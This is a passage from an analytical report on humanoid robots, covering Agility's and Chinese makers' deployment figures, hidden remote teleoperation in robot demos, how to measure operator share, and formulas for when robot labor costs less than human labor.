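Agility's plan to list on the stock market forced it to disclose how much customers pay. In 2025 it had $1.8 million in sales and an operating loss of $140 million. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's reading of the filing, found that $1.1 million of those sales were to parties with ties to the company. Most of that came from one investor, in connection with an order for five robots at $210,000 each. At that price, Agility's robot sales for the year amount to only about seven machines.

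Most paying customers pay for Digit as a service. Agility's accounts combine that income with income from training and software support, and the total was $213,349 in 2025. At the $8,500 a month that Agility quotes for its next model, that total would pay for about two robots for a year. Yet the accounts also include $15.9 million of equipment, mostly robots at customers' sites, so many of Digit's hours must have been cheap or free trials.

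Agility also has an order worth more than $300 million for 1,000 robots over three years. It comes from a single customer and depends on Agility meeting certain milestones. The customer receives rights to Agility shares as the robots go into service, so the order is weaker evidence than a plain cash purchase. Sankar argues that the real test will be whether the customer renews after the three years.

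Agility's earlier forecasts are a reason to be cautious about its current one. In July 2024 its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said the company would roll out hundreds of its Digit robots and planned thousands for the following year, according to Fortune (2024). Agility now expects to have about 800 of the next model at work in 2027.

### Chinese production lines

AgiBot has published more detailed output figures than any other Chinese maker. Its G2 robots work at a tablet factory in Nanchang owned by the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. They place tablets in testing fixtures, take them out and separate the good ones from the faulty. In April, AgiBot (2026) reported 19 to 20 seconds per operation, a success rate above 99.9 percent and about 3,000 tablets per shift.

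In June the company livestreamed the line for six days. According to AgiBot (2026), the robots completed 64,828 tasks in just over 64 hours, with a 99.99 percent success rate. That means about six failures, or one every ten hours. The Shanghai government reported that eight robots took part. If all eight ran throughout, each completed a task about every 28 seconds, somewhat slower than the April figure.

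The run reached the top step of the scale, but only briefly. The Shanghai government describes it as round-the-clock "prototype validation," although 64 hours over six days is less than 11 hours a day. AgiBot chose the week and the task, and its figures omit a human worker's speed at the same station. In April, AgiBot planned to have 100 robots working by the third quarter. A fleet of that size with the same failure rate over several months would be much stronger evidence.

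The battery maker CATL uses humanoids for a harder task. Its robot Xiaomo plugs connectors into battery packs, which is difficult because the attached cables can twist and sag. CATL says Xiaomo succeeds more than 99 percent of the time and works about as fast as a skilled worker, according to Assembly Magazine. VnExpress' *World's largest EV battery maker CATL rolls out humanoid robots* reports that Xiaomo does nearly three times a person's daily workload because it works around the clock. That is consistent with the claim about its speed, since a day holds three eight-hour shifts.

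If 1 percent of connections failed, the robots would make about 650 errors in 65,000 attempts, compared with AgiBot's six, although connectors are much harder to handle than tablets. Someone or something would have to catch those errors. Xiaomo's maker is one of CATL's partner companies, so CATL is not a fully independent customer.

CATL is also trying Galbot's wheeled robots. Galbot announced successful tests there in March, and its S1 model has since started work, according to Gasgoo's *Galbot's Galbot S1 begins operations at CATL's factory*. The 99 percent success rate applies only to Xiaomo.

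UBTECH sells mainly to makers of cars and electronics. Counterpoint Research reports that the company has raised its 2026 target for its industrial model from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. UBTECH delivered roughly 970 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and if most of them went to factories, it supplied about a third of all humanoids used in manufacturing. The deliveries show that companies are willing to pay for the robots, but not how many hours the robots work or how often they fail.

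| Deployment | Running time | Work done | Pace | Failures | Highest step reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW | over 1,250 hours | over 90,000 parts | 150 seconds per cycle; target 84 | – | Pilot |
| Digit at nine sites | over 65,000 hours | over 100,000 totes at one site | – | – | Paid pilot; large conditional order |
| AgiBot G2 at Longcheer, June | over 64 hours | 64,828 tasks | about 28 seconds per task | about 6 | Continuous shifts, for six days |
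| Xiaomo at CATL | – | nearly 3 times a worker's daily load | same as a skilled worker | under 1% | Continuous shifts, partial figures |

### Tesla and Boston Dynamics

There is less evidence that Tesla's Optimus and Boston Dynamics' humanoid, two of the best-known robots, do regular work. In the Optimus demonstration that Rivière and Denain examined, the robot picked up a trash bag, opened a bin and dropped the bag in. It did this in a training warehouse and did not have to close the bag or carry it anywhere. Tesla can use Optimus in its own plants, so it may never have an outside customer whose payments would serve as evidence. Published figures on the robot's output would therefore matter more.

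Boston Dynamics was only beginning tests with the carmaker Hyundai in January. Its chief executive, Robert Playter, said on a panel moderated by McKinsey that he expected more advanced pilots in 2027 and factory deployment around 2028. On the same panel, Mikell Taylor, General Motors' head of robotics strategy, said that some of the newer AI-driven robots were still far from ready for car plants.

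Playter added that companies often take two to three years to get used to robots before they want more. If so, repeat orders will come years after the robots are capable of the work, and the scarcity of such orders in 2026 is weak evidence about what the newest robots can do. Cotra expects a shorter delay inside the AI industry. A chip or data-center company that moved from a first pilot to a large second order within a year would support her view.

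### Robots built for one job

Specialized robots already do much of the work that humanoid makers are aiming for, and they do it at scale. Amazon has deployed more than a million robots in its facilities, though most have little autonomy. One of the more capable is Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows items as different as books and bags of candy at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics sells Stretch, a robot that unloads heavy boxes from shipping containers, apparently faster than people do. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99 percent of the time, and possibly 99.9 percent.

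A warehouse that can buy a machine like Stretch has little reason to wait for a humanoid to do the same job. Humanoids would have to be the better choice for the remaining tasks, which vary too much or come up too rarely to justify a dedicated machine. This is another reason transfer matters so much to their makers. A slow start for humanoids would therefore not show that automation as a whole had stalled.

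Large numbers of specialized robots have not removed the need for people either. Amazon had about 88,000 employees in 2012. Over the next 13 years, it hired another 1.4 million people while deploying its million robots, according to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. The testimony presents this as proof that robots help a business grow and hire. But Amazon's business also grew greatly over that period, so the figures don't show whether each package takes more or less labor than before.

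People at these sites now do the work that the machines don't. Vulcan requests help from a person when it encounters an item it can't handle. An employee has to bring Stretch to each container, so without people it would stop after emptying the current one.

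## How much of the work credited to robots is done by people at a distance?

People also help robots from a distance, out of sight of customers and viewers. Makers of general-purpose robots don't appear to publish how many hours this takes, so the human share of the work is unknown. The documented cases range from a newspaper's test of a home robot, which a person steered throughout, to a package-sorting run in which the maker says nobody intervened for 50 hours.

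### Four forms of remote help

In teleoperation, a remote person directly controls the robot's movements, often with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. In remote assistance, the person only advises a machine that otherwise controls itself, for example by telling it which of two boxes to pick up. Driverless taxis also rely on remote assistance.

| Form of help | What the person does | What an onlooker sees | Human hours per robot hour |
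|---|---|---|---|
| Full teleoperation | Steers every movement | A robot at work, often a slow one | 1 or more |
| Takeover after a failure | Steers until the robot is past the problem | A pause, then normal work | The share of time spent steering, plus any time spent watching |
| Remote assistance | Answers a question or chooses an option | A short pause, or nothing | Usually small, plus any time on standby |
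| Supervision of many robots | Watches screens and steps in if necessary | Nothing, until a robot fails | 1 divided by the number of robots |

Video rarely shows how a robot is being controlled. The operator is off camera, the same motors move the robot whoever is in control, and an editor can cut the pauses before help arrives. The robot may also be following a fixed script, which needs no operator but can't adapt if something moves. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot*, a 2024 article based on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, describes this preprogrammed control as a third type alongside autonomy and teleoperation.

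### Tesla's party and 1X's home robot

At a Tesla event near Los Angeles in October 2024, the company's humanoid Optimus robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. Employees elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions, although the robots walked on their own, according to unnamed insiders in The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). Elon Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, which left too little time to prepare the software.

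In a video apparently from the event, a voice from a robot bartender admits to having human help. Musk didn't mention the human help on the webcast. Gene Munster, a technology investor, said afterwards that he had been "fooled."

The human help behind NEO, a home robot made by the California company 1X, has been misunderstood more than concealed. 1X began taking orders in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) said in *NEO Home Robot* that NEO would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights from the first day. For chores it didn't know, owners could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it. The announcement also advertised laundry folding and tidying, but didn't specify whether NEO could already do them alone.

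The Wall Street Journal published a test of NEO the same day. During the test, a voice said, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building," according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). Even with a person steering, NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher, according to an extract in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025).

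1X labeled two scenes in its video as autonomous, one of NEO answering the door and one of it putting away dishes. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that everything the video presented as AI was fully autonomous. That may well be true, but viewers had to notice which scenes lacked the label.

Børnich hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026. In July, 1X showed NEO's new hands changing a light bulb and picking grapes. Engineers had preprogrammed some of the movements and steered others, as 钟 reported in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (2026), citing an interview in Wired. The Next Web's *Home robots already walk* (2026) described NEO's autonomy that month as a work in progress. 1X planned its first deliveries to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Owners have therefore had little or no time to report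 how often 1X's remote experts step in.

### Figure's claims of autonomy

Figure, whose robots loaded metal parts at BMW, makes stronger claims. In May 2026 it livestreamed its humanoids sorting packages. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said in The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026) that they handled close to 60,000 in around 50 hours with no teleoperation. Those totals work out to three seconds per package, the pace Adcock gave. That speed is weak evidence that the robots weren't teleoperated, since teleoperated robots tend to be slow, as NEO was.

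Some viewers suspected remote operation because a robot seemed to touch its head, as an operator might when adjusting a headset. Adcock replied that the robots raise their left hand out of the way every time they turn for packages. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* also found the headset theory unconvincing.

A similar gesture had drawn attention at a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, when an Optimus knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands toward its head and fell backward. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the cause is unknown. Tesla has trained its robots with workers in headsets and motion-capture suits, and software that learns from such recordings might copy the workers' habits. A human-looking gesture is therefore poor evidence that a person is controlling the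 robot at that moment.

A better test would be to cut the robot's network connection. Figure says its software runs entirely on the robot, so an independent observer could disconnect a robot during a shift and see whether it kept sorting. If it did, nobody was steering it remotely, but if it stopped, that wouldn't prove someone had been, because some autonomous robots depend on AI running on a distant server.

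Even an autonomous demonstration doesn't show how often a robot would need help in regular use. In one video, a Figure robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions without intervention, but the company gave no error rates, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*.

Figure's September 2026 test in 30 unfamiliar homes is more informative. The robots succeeded in 56 percent of attempts, and any attempt in which a person had to step in for safety counted as a failure. If remote operators had to redo the other 44 percent at the robots' speed, they would be steering for roughly 30 to 44 percent of the robots' working time, depending on how long each failed attempt lasted.

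Few makers label their videos as consistently as Figure does. In late October, Token Runner, a little-known website, checked ten videos from robot makers. Three, all from Figure, were labeled as showing an autonomous robot, and one from AgiBot was partly labeled. Five from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH had no label, and the site couldn't check the one from 1X. The sample is tiny, and a missing label doesn't mean that a person was steering the robot.

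### Measuring the help

Operator share is the hours of human control, assistance and supervision per hour of robot work. It is 1 when each robot has a full-time operator, and 0 when nobody controls, advises or watches the robots. Interventions per hour is the number of times a person steps in per hour of robot operation. Mean working time between interventions is how long the robot works alone, on average, before it needs help again.

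If a robot needs *n* interventions per hour and each lasts *d* hours on average, people spend *n* × *d* hours helping it per hour of operation. It works for an average of (1 − *nd*)/*n* hours between interventions.

If one operator looks after ten robots and each needs six minutes of help an hour, the operator is busy the whole hour and the operator share is 0.1. Each robot works alone for 54 minutes at a time if its help comes in a single call, but for four and a half minutes at a time if it comes in twelve evenly spaced 30-second calls. The operator share is the same in both cases, but with the shorter calls, the operator has to switch robots 120 times an hour.

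Companies can make the human share of robots' work look smaller by choosing what to count. If one remote operator covers ten robots for an hour and helps each for two minutes, the operator is active for 20 minutes. A company that left out standby time could divide those 20 minutes by the ten robot-hours and report a share of 0.03. The operator was at work for the full hour, so the true share is 0.1.

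*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports a field trial in which legged robots surveyed forests. The robots navigated autonomously for more than 90 percent of mission time, and most interventions took under 20 seconds. Counting only the time people spent driving gives an operator share below 0.1. If someone also watched each robot throughout, counting that time would raise the share to at least 1.

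Interventions per hour can also mislead, because a company could report fewer of them while using more human labor. *AURA* (2026), a study of shared control for machines that navigate cities, simulated takeovers of different lengths in 29 scenarios. When people kept control for longer, they took over less often, because a single takeover covered several problems, but they spent more time in control overall.

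Success rates, such as AgiBot's 99.99 percent on its tablet line, are also hard to interpret without knowing whether a task counts as a success if a person helped to finish it.

### Why averages hide the peaks

The operator in the example is fully occupied only if the calls arrive one after another, without gaps or overlaps. If each robot instead needs help at random for 10 percent of the time, and always gets it immediately, there is a 35 percent chance at any moment that no robot needs help and a 26 percent chance that two or more do.

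When one operator serves ten robots, some robots have to wait for help. In a standard queueing model where a robot works for an average of 54 minutes and then needs an average of six minutes of help, each robot spends about a sixth of its time waiting. A second operator would shorten the waits but double the ratio of operators to robots. Having ten operators share 100 robots would also shorten the waits, without raising the ratio, because random requests for help even out over a larger group.

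Pooling doesn't help when many robots fail for the same reason, such as a faulty software update or a new type of packaging. If all ten robots stop at once and each needs six minutes of help, the last one waits 54 minutes. In a network outage, remote operators can't reach the robots, so someone has to go to the site.

The AI production stack could therefore depend on people far more than its average operator share suggests. A chip plant with a share of 0.01 might run for months with almost no human help, then stop permanently after one bad update if nobody was available to fix it.

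### Does teleoperation remove labor or move it?

Teleoperated robots can become common without reducing human work. The Robot Report argued that 1X should sell NEO as a way for people to work remotely, so that one "remote maid" could work across homes, hotels or care facilities miles away. If a teleoperated robot is slower than a person, as NEO was at folding shirts, the chore takes more human hours than doing it by hand.

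Moving labor off site still eases part of the physical-labor bottleneck. With capable enough teleoperated robots, a mine like the one in Lee's example would no longer need a person on site for its rare tasks, and one office worker could cover many mines. But this would not bring the stack any closer to AI self-sufficiency, because the robots would stop doing those tasks if the workers died.

The opposite view is that operators are training their replacements, because software can learn which movements to make from recordings of people steering robots. Børnich has defended NEO's reliance on operators on these grounds. Daring Fireball dismissed the argument, doubting that 1X would ever achieve a practical degree of autonomy with NEO. That looks too pessimistic as a general judgment, because robots have learned many individual tasks this way, but it is less certain whether those skills transfer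 to unfamiliar homes.

Robot makers are also finding other sources of training data. In AAP's *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, a company press release, 1X calls the speed at which operators can collect data a long-standing bottleneck and says that NEO can now improve using video models and data it collects itself. Figure reports in *Project Go-Big* that its robots learned to navigate cluttered spaces using video filmed from a person's viewpoint, without robot demonstrations. In its 30-home test, pretraining on human video raised the success rate from 9 to 56 percent, with the task-specific data held fixed. If such methods keep working, companies will need fewer operators for training, and any who remain are more likely to be there because the robots can't do the work alone.

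The trend in operator share can help settle which view is right for a given job. If operators are mainly teaching the robots, their share should fall over successive months at the same sites and on the same tasks. A fall across a whole fleet is weaker evidence, since the company may have added easier work.

Total operator hours can also rise while robots become more independent. If a fleet doubled every six months, as humanoid output recently has, and operators' share of its working hours halved every year, operator hours would still double every year.

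### What a disclosure standard would contain

A useful disclosure would cover a stated task, site and period, including bad days. It would give the robots' operating hours and the hours people spent controlling, assisting and supervising them, including standby time. It would also give the number and average length of interventions, and specify whether assisted tasks count as successes. To show peak demand for help, it would include the number of operators on duty and the largest number of robots that needed help at once.

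Videos need less detail. A label on each scene could show whether the robot was autonomous, preprogrammed or teleoperated, whether the footage was sped up, and how many attempts it took. For claims that matter to investors or governments, an outside auditor could compare the published hours with network logs and operators' work schedules.

No regulator or standards body appears to require makers of general-purpose robots to disclose how much of the robots' work is done by people remotely. Laws against deceptive advertising may cover a false claim of autonomy, but they don't specify which hours companies must record. California set a partial precedent when it required companies testing self-driving cars, for years, to report how often a person had to take over.

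## When does an hour of robot work cost less than an hour of human work?

A robot reaches cost parity when it delivers the same finished work as a person at the same cost. In theory, a moderately priced humanoid that needs little help can already do this when compared with workers on some American wages, even at half human speed. No maker has published enough data to show that a real one has. Makers advertise purchase prices, but the cost of the work can depend more on a robot's speed, its working life and its operator share, which is the number of human hours spent on each hour of robot work.

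### The cost formula

A buyer pays for a robot once, so the price has to be spread over the years the robot lasts. The yearly capital charge is the payment that would pay off the price, with interest, over that time. For a price *P*, a life of *L* years and an interest rate *r*, the charge is *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*L*). For an illustrative robot that costs $30,000 and lasts three years, the charge at 10 percent interest is about $12,000.

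Maintenance adds $5,000 a year, for a total of $17,000. If the robot works 4,000 hours a year, about two full-time human jobs, that is $4.25 an hour. Electricity adds roughly $0.10, and an operator share of 0.1 at a wage of $30 an hour adds $3. An hour of robot work therefore costs about $7.35.

But this robot works at half human speed, so it needs two hours to do what a person does in one. The cost per human-equivalent hour is $14.70. In symbols:

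*C* = ((*K* + *M*) / *H* + *E* + *s* × *w*) / *v*

Here *K* is the yearly capital charge, *M* is yearly maintenance, *H* is hours worked per year, *E* is energy per hour, *s* is the operator share, *w* is the operator's hourly wage, and *v* is the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
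| None | $14.70 |
| The robot is free, but still needs maintenance | $8.70 |
| No operators | $8.70 |
| Full human speed | $7.35 |
| One-third of human speed | $22.05 |
| 2,000 hours a year | $23.20 |
| The robot lasts one year | $25.20 |
| Operator share of 0.5 | $38.70 |

Making the robot free saves no more than eliminating its operators, and doubling its speed saves more than either. With an operator share of 0.5, the operators alone cost $30 per human-equivalent hour. If they earn as much as the workers the robot replaces, a half-speed robot with that operator share can't save money, whatever its purchase price. In general, a robot can't match the cost of human labor when its operator cost per human-equivalent hour, *s* × *w* / *v*, is higher than the worker's wage. A company can reduce this cost by hiring operators in a country where pay is lower.

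The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose a robot does 120 tasks an hour and fails at 1 percent of them, and a person needs five minutes to fix each failure. The fixes take six minutes of human time per robot hour, as much as the operator share in the example. The formula also leaves out the cost of setup, which can be high when engineers have to tune a robot to each new job.

### What humanoids cost to buy

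Humanoid robots cost from about $1,500 to several hundred thousand dollars. Most of the Chinese prices below come from China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) and are converted at the June exchange rate. The G1's price is from Fortune (2026).

| Robot | Price | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | 9,998 yuan ($1,500) | Starting price, consumer model |
| Unitree R1 | 26,900 yuan ($4,000) | Starting price |
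| Booster K1 | 29,900 yuan ($4,400) | Starting price |
| Astribot T1 | 89,900 yuan ($13,300) | Starting price, industrial model |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | List price |
| 1X NEO | $20,000 | List price, home model |
| Leju Kuavo series | 308,100 yuan ($45,000) | Average sale in 2025 |
| Agility Digit | $210,000 | One order in 2025 |

A starting price usually buys only the most basic version, so average revenue per robot is a better guide to what customers pay. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026, as reported by Global Times, works out to about 206,000 yuan ($30,000) per humanoid shipped. Its average price was at most that, because the revenue includes other income. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 202,000 yuan, so AgiBot's figures show no sign of the sharp fall in prices that the cheapest models suggest.

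The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 260,000 in 2024 and 167,000 in the first three quarters of 2025. The average cost of making one fell only from 73,200 yuan to 62,200 over the same period, according to China Daily, so cheaper production accounts for just 11,000 yuan of the 426,000 yuan price drop. Unitree sold only five humanoids in 2023, all full-size and at about eight times their production cost, and most of its later sales were of the smaller G1.

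The markup is still shrinking. Unitree's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 58 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 51 percent in the third, according to Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026). If production costs had stayed the same, that would mean a price cut of about 14 percent. Even at 51 percent, Unitree could halve its prices and still cover production costs, though not research or marketing. A company that builds robots for its own factories already pays the production cost instead of the market price.

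Independent estimates of parts costs are higher than Unitree's figures. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) puts the parts for a humanoid built in China at $35,000 in 2025, and at $90,000 to $100,000 for robots at the pilot stage. Unitree's production cost of about $9,000 is probably lower because most of its humanoids are smaller than an adult and lack elaborate hands.

Actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move the joints, make up 40 to 60 percent of a humanoid robot's parts cost, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Sensors account for 10 to 20 percent, computing for 10 to 15 percent, and the frame and battery for 5 to 10 percent each. Cheaper AI chips would therefore lower the price of the body only slightly.

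### Experience curves

For many products, cost falls by a constant fraction each time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubles. This pattern is called an experience curve. If the fraction is 20 percent, a $30,000 robot costs $24,000 after one doubling, $19,200 after two and $15,360 after three. Cost is proportional to *X*^−*b*, where *X* is cumulative output, so each doubling multiplies cost by 2^−*b*.

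Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) collected estimates of how many doublings of cumulative production it takes to halve costs in different sectors. It takes about three for the economy as a whole, a fall of 21 percent per doubling, and two to five for a group of mostly electrical products. For robots, Forethought found only an estimate of one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest. ARK didn't publish its data, and a 50 percent fall per doubling would be extraordinary for a machine made largely of motors and metal.

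Unitree's four-legged robots have followed a more ordinary cost curve. The average cost of making one fell from about 21,500 yuan in 2023 to 12,100 in the first nine months of 2025, while cumulative sales since the start of 2022 rose from about 5,500 to 30,600. The cost fell by an average of about 21 percent per doubling of cumulative sales, although changes in the mix of models may have contributed. Low prices can also reflect differences between companies. According to Denain and Rivière, Chinese makers sell quadrupeds for over 90 percent less than Boston Dynamics, with basic models starting at about $1,600.

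Unitree's figures don't yet give a reliable estimate of how much the cost of a humanoid falls with each doubling of cumulative sales. Between 2023 and September 2025, cumulative sales grew from five to nearly 4,000, more than nine doublings, while average production cost fell only 15 percent, or less than 2 percent per doubling. But the average cost was higher in 2024, at about 82,000 yuan, and measuring from that year gives a fall of 8 percent per doubling. Selling prices since 2024 fell faster, by about 13 percent per doubling, because the markup also shrank. A reliable estimate would need data on one model, or several of similar size and ability, over several doublings.

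Humanoids may also get cheaper more slowly than the rapid growth in their output suggests. The consultant Guo Tao told China Daily that more than half of their core components, including motors and gears, can come from electric-car suppliers. Those suppliers already make such parts in large numbers, so doubling humanoid output adds little to their experience. Doubling output should do more to lower the cost of parts that few other products use, such as dexterous hands.

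Bank of America expects the parts cost of a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 to below $17,000 by 2030. The bank's shipment forecast implies about seven doublings of cumulative output by then, so it is assuming that the cost falls only about 10 percent per doubling. If the cost fell 20 percent per doubling, the parts would cost about $7,300 by 2030. But the bank forecast that makers would ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026, and Counterpoint had counted only about 38,000 by the end of September. If output grows more slowly than forecast, the savings will come later.

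Shortages of parts could also interrupt the fall in prices. Each humanoid needs dozens of reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's speed into force. Denain and Rivière calculate that current supply would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, and Bank of America expects shipments to reach that number in 2028. Reducer makers would have to expand before then to keep prices from rising, and Denain and Rivière think they can.

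An experience curve for hardware affects only part of the cost of robot work. If the price of the $30,000 robot halved and nothing else changed, the robot would do an hour's worth of human work for $11.70 instead of $14.70. Speed and operator share depend mainly on software, which can improve much faster than hardware or not improve at all.

### Wear, repairs and idle time

No humanoid maker appears to publish how long its robots last, how often they break down or what repairs cost. Figure AI reports "minimal hardware failures" in more than 1,250 hours of its BMW pilot but doesn't say how many. The pilot ran for about six months, so a full year at that pace would be about 2,500 hours. If the illustrative robot worked only that much, it would cost $19.80 per human-equivalent hour, a third more than in the example.

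Maintaining an ordinary service robot costs 10 to 20 percent of its purchase price each year, according to a guide reproduced in *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark that scores delivery robots on their economic cost. The $5,000 in the example is 17 percent of the purchase price. The guide warns that humanoids will cost more to maintain if they need a specialist to repair them. Bank of America Institute considers current humanoids too fragile for factories that run around the clock, and lists limited battery life as another obstacle.

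Hands are a particular problem because they are delicate and expensive. He Xiaopeng, chairman of the Chinese carmaker XPeng, said in November 2025 that humanoids wore out quickly when the company tested them on tightening screws. According to GMT8 Press' *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (2025), he added that the cost of making one hand equaled the cost of employing a worker for several years. XPeng builds humanoids, so he had no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

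Other makers' hands must be far cheaper than XPeng's. Gasgoo's *Can a 500-Yuan Dexterous Hand Grasp the Industry's Lifeline?* cites a brokerage estimate that hands make up about 17 percent of a humanoid's cost, which would be about $5,100 for a $30,000 robot. Replacing the hands every three months would add $20,400 a year and raise the cost per human-equivalent hour from $14.70 to $24.90.

A rental price can be a better guide to the cost of robot work than a purchase price, because a maker that rents out its robots normally bears the risk that they break. Agility plans to charge $8,500 a month for its next model. At 4,000 hours a year, that is $25.50 an hour, not counting any operator time, or $51 for the work a person does in an hour if the robot works at half human speed. 1X's home robot rents for $499 a month, but a household that used it for two hours a day would pay about $8 an hour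 for a machine that is much slower than a person at some chores.

AgiBot has proposed a measure that would fill some of these gaps. According to Z Finance, Worken ("effective intelligent work hours") is based on the number of active robots, how long they work autonomously and how productive they are. If AgiBot published the three components separately for each site, outsiders could estimate *H* and *v* for real robots, but they would still need repair costs and operator hours.

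### Many thresholds

At $14.70 an hour, the illustrative robot costs less than some American workers and more than others. Forethought gives a range of $13 to $26 an hour for laborers in the United States. In Virginia, farms that hired foreign workers under the H-2A visa program in 2024 had to pay at least $15.81 an hour, according to *Human vs. Teleoperated Robots in Vineyard Management* (2025). Mexico's general minimum wage in 2026 is 315 pesos a day, or roughly $2 an hour.

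For each wage, the table shows the lowest speed at which the robot breaks even if its operator share is 0.1, and the highest operator share at which it still breaks even if it works at half human speed.

| Hourly wage | Example | Lowest speed | Highest operator share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26 | US laborers, top of the range | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| $15.81 | H-2A farmworkers in Virginia | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| $13 | US laborers, bottom of the range | 0.57 | 0.07 |
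| $5 | Hypothetical low-wage factory | 1.47 | None |
| $2 | Minimum wage in Mexico | 3.7 | None |

Cheaper operators wouldn't be enough to make the robot competitive in low-wage countries. Even with operators paid $2 an hour, it would cost about $9 per human-equivalent hour, because the machine and its maintenance cost the same everywhere. Germany's minimum wage, €13.90 an hour in 2026, is close to the Virginia farm rate, so the robot could pay for itself in Germany years before it did in Mexico. For tasks of equal difficulty in the AI supply chain, robots would probably become as cheap as human workers in rich countries' data centers before they did in poor countries' mines and parts factories.

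Employers pay more for labor than wages. Farms that hire workers on H-2A visas must also cover their housing and transportation, and most employers pay payroll taxes or insurance. A robot can therefore cost somewhat more per hour than a worker's wage and still be cheaper than the worker.

The threshold also depends on the task, since a robot that does one job quickly may do another very badly. The vineyard study compared people with teleoperated robots in a simulation. In one scenario, a worker took an average of 3.77 hours to deal with 30 diseased targets, at a labor cost of about $60. A robot would have to do the same work for less. The study doesn't establish whether one could, because no public source gives the running costs of a comparable robot. Most claims of cost parity likewise compare a well-documented wage with guesses about the robot's costs.

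Analysts disagree about whether any humanoid matches the cost of human labor in practice. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that Unitree's robots are becoming cheap enough to replace labor, and estimated that more than 250 were probably doing so. China Daily reports that Unitree sold nearly 39,000 humanoids and quadrupeds from 2023 to 2025, so 250 would be less than 1% of those sales.

The Robot Report (2026) argues that humanoids cost too much for all but a few uses, and cites one developer's figure of several hundred thousand dollars per robot. At $300,000, the capital charge alone would be about $60 per human-equivalent hour in the example. The high and low prices could both be right, but for different machines. Unitree's robots are cheap, but most buyers want them for research, teaching or shows, while the expensive robots are built for industrial work.

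### Repairs and cheaper machines

Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but in his debate with Cotra he objected that a low purchase price is no use if the robot keeps breaking. Suppose the illustrative robot alternates between a week of work and a week at the factory, where someone replaces an elbow motor for $500. It works half as many hours, and its 26 repairs a year cost $13,000. At the same purchase price, each human-equivalent hour now costs $31.20, more than double the original figure.

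His other objection is that humanoids have to compete with specialized machines as well as with people. In parcel sorting, the best humanoids handle around 1,000 items an hour and specialized robots handle 1,300 to nearly 3,000, according to The Robot Report. Figure's run in May averaged about 1,200, still slower than the specialized robots.

Cotra and Lee discussed a common arrangement in which a simpler machine does 90 percent of a task and a person does the rest, such as carrying over a box of parts. If the machine costs $5 per human-equivalent hour and the person earns $20 an hour, the average cost is $6.50 an hour. A humanoid that did the whole job for $14.70 an hour would cost less than the worker alone but more than the worker and simpler machine together.

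Having the humanoid take over only the person's 10 percent would cost much more than keeping the person at $20 an hour, provided that person had other work for the rest of the week. If the whole job takes 4,000 human hours a year, that 10 percent takes a person 400 hours and the humanoid 800. The owner would then spread the robot's yearly costs over 800 hours instead of 4,000, and each human-equivalent hour would cost between $39 and $49, depending on how much maintenance the lighter use saved. A robot that could move between many such jobs would spread its costs over more hours, but it would need to be good at all of them.

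This makes Lee's objection strong for the physical-labor bottleneck. Cheap specialized machines can achieve most of the possible savings in labor costs while leaving a person at every site. But Lee also said that very cheap, reliable humanoids would be valuable even with poor hands, since companies could redesign equipment to suit them, such as by adding bigger knobs. A humanoid's repair costs and working life are therefore better indicators for his side of the debate than the launch of another $4,000 model.

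### What parity does and doesn't prove

Companies have a motive to replace people at scale once an hour of robot work costs no more than an hour of human work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a $100,000 robot could work five times the hours of an employee on $50,000 a year and pay for itself in under six months. This assumes that the robot works as fast as a person, needs no operators and has negligible repairs. Suppose instead that it works at half human speed for 4,000 hours a year, needs 0.1 hours of operator time for each hour it runs, and costs 15 percent of its price a year to maintain. It would then replace one employee and save about $22,600 a year after running costs. At that rate it would take more than four years to pay for itself, longer than the three-year life in the example.

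The incentive to buy robots can grow quickly once their work costs less than human work. Against a $26 wage, the illustrative $30,000 robot saves its owner about $23,000 a year at half human speed, after all its costs, and about $75,000 at full speed. A software update that took robots already in use from half to full human speed would more than triple the savings without changing the robots' price. Rising orders from factories would be a sign that buyers had noticed the savings. Orders from laboratories wouldn't be, because laboratories can use research budgets to buy robots that never earn back their cost, as Z Finance points out.

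However, robots could reach cost parity on many tasks and still be unable to do some necessary ones. When a robot can't do a task, its speed *v* is zero and the formula gives no finite cost. An average over the tasks robots already do excludes these cases, so it could fall well below human wages while chip plants and power grids still needed people for work no robot can do.

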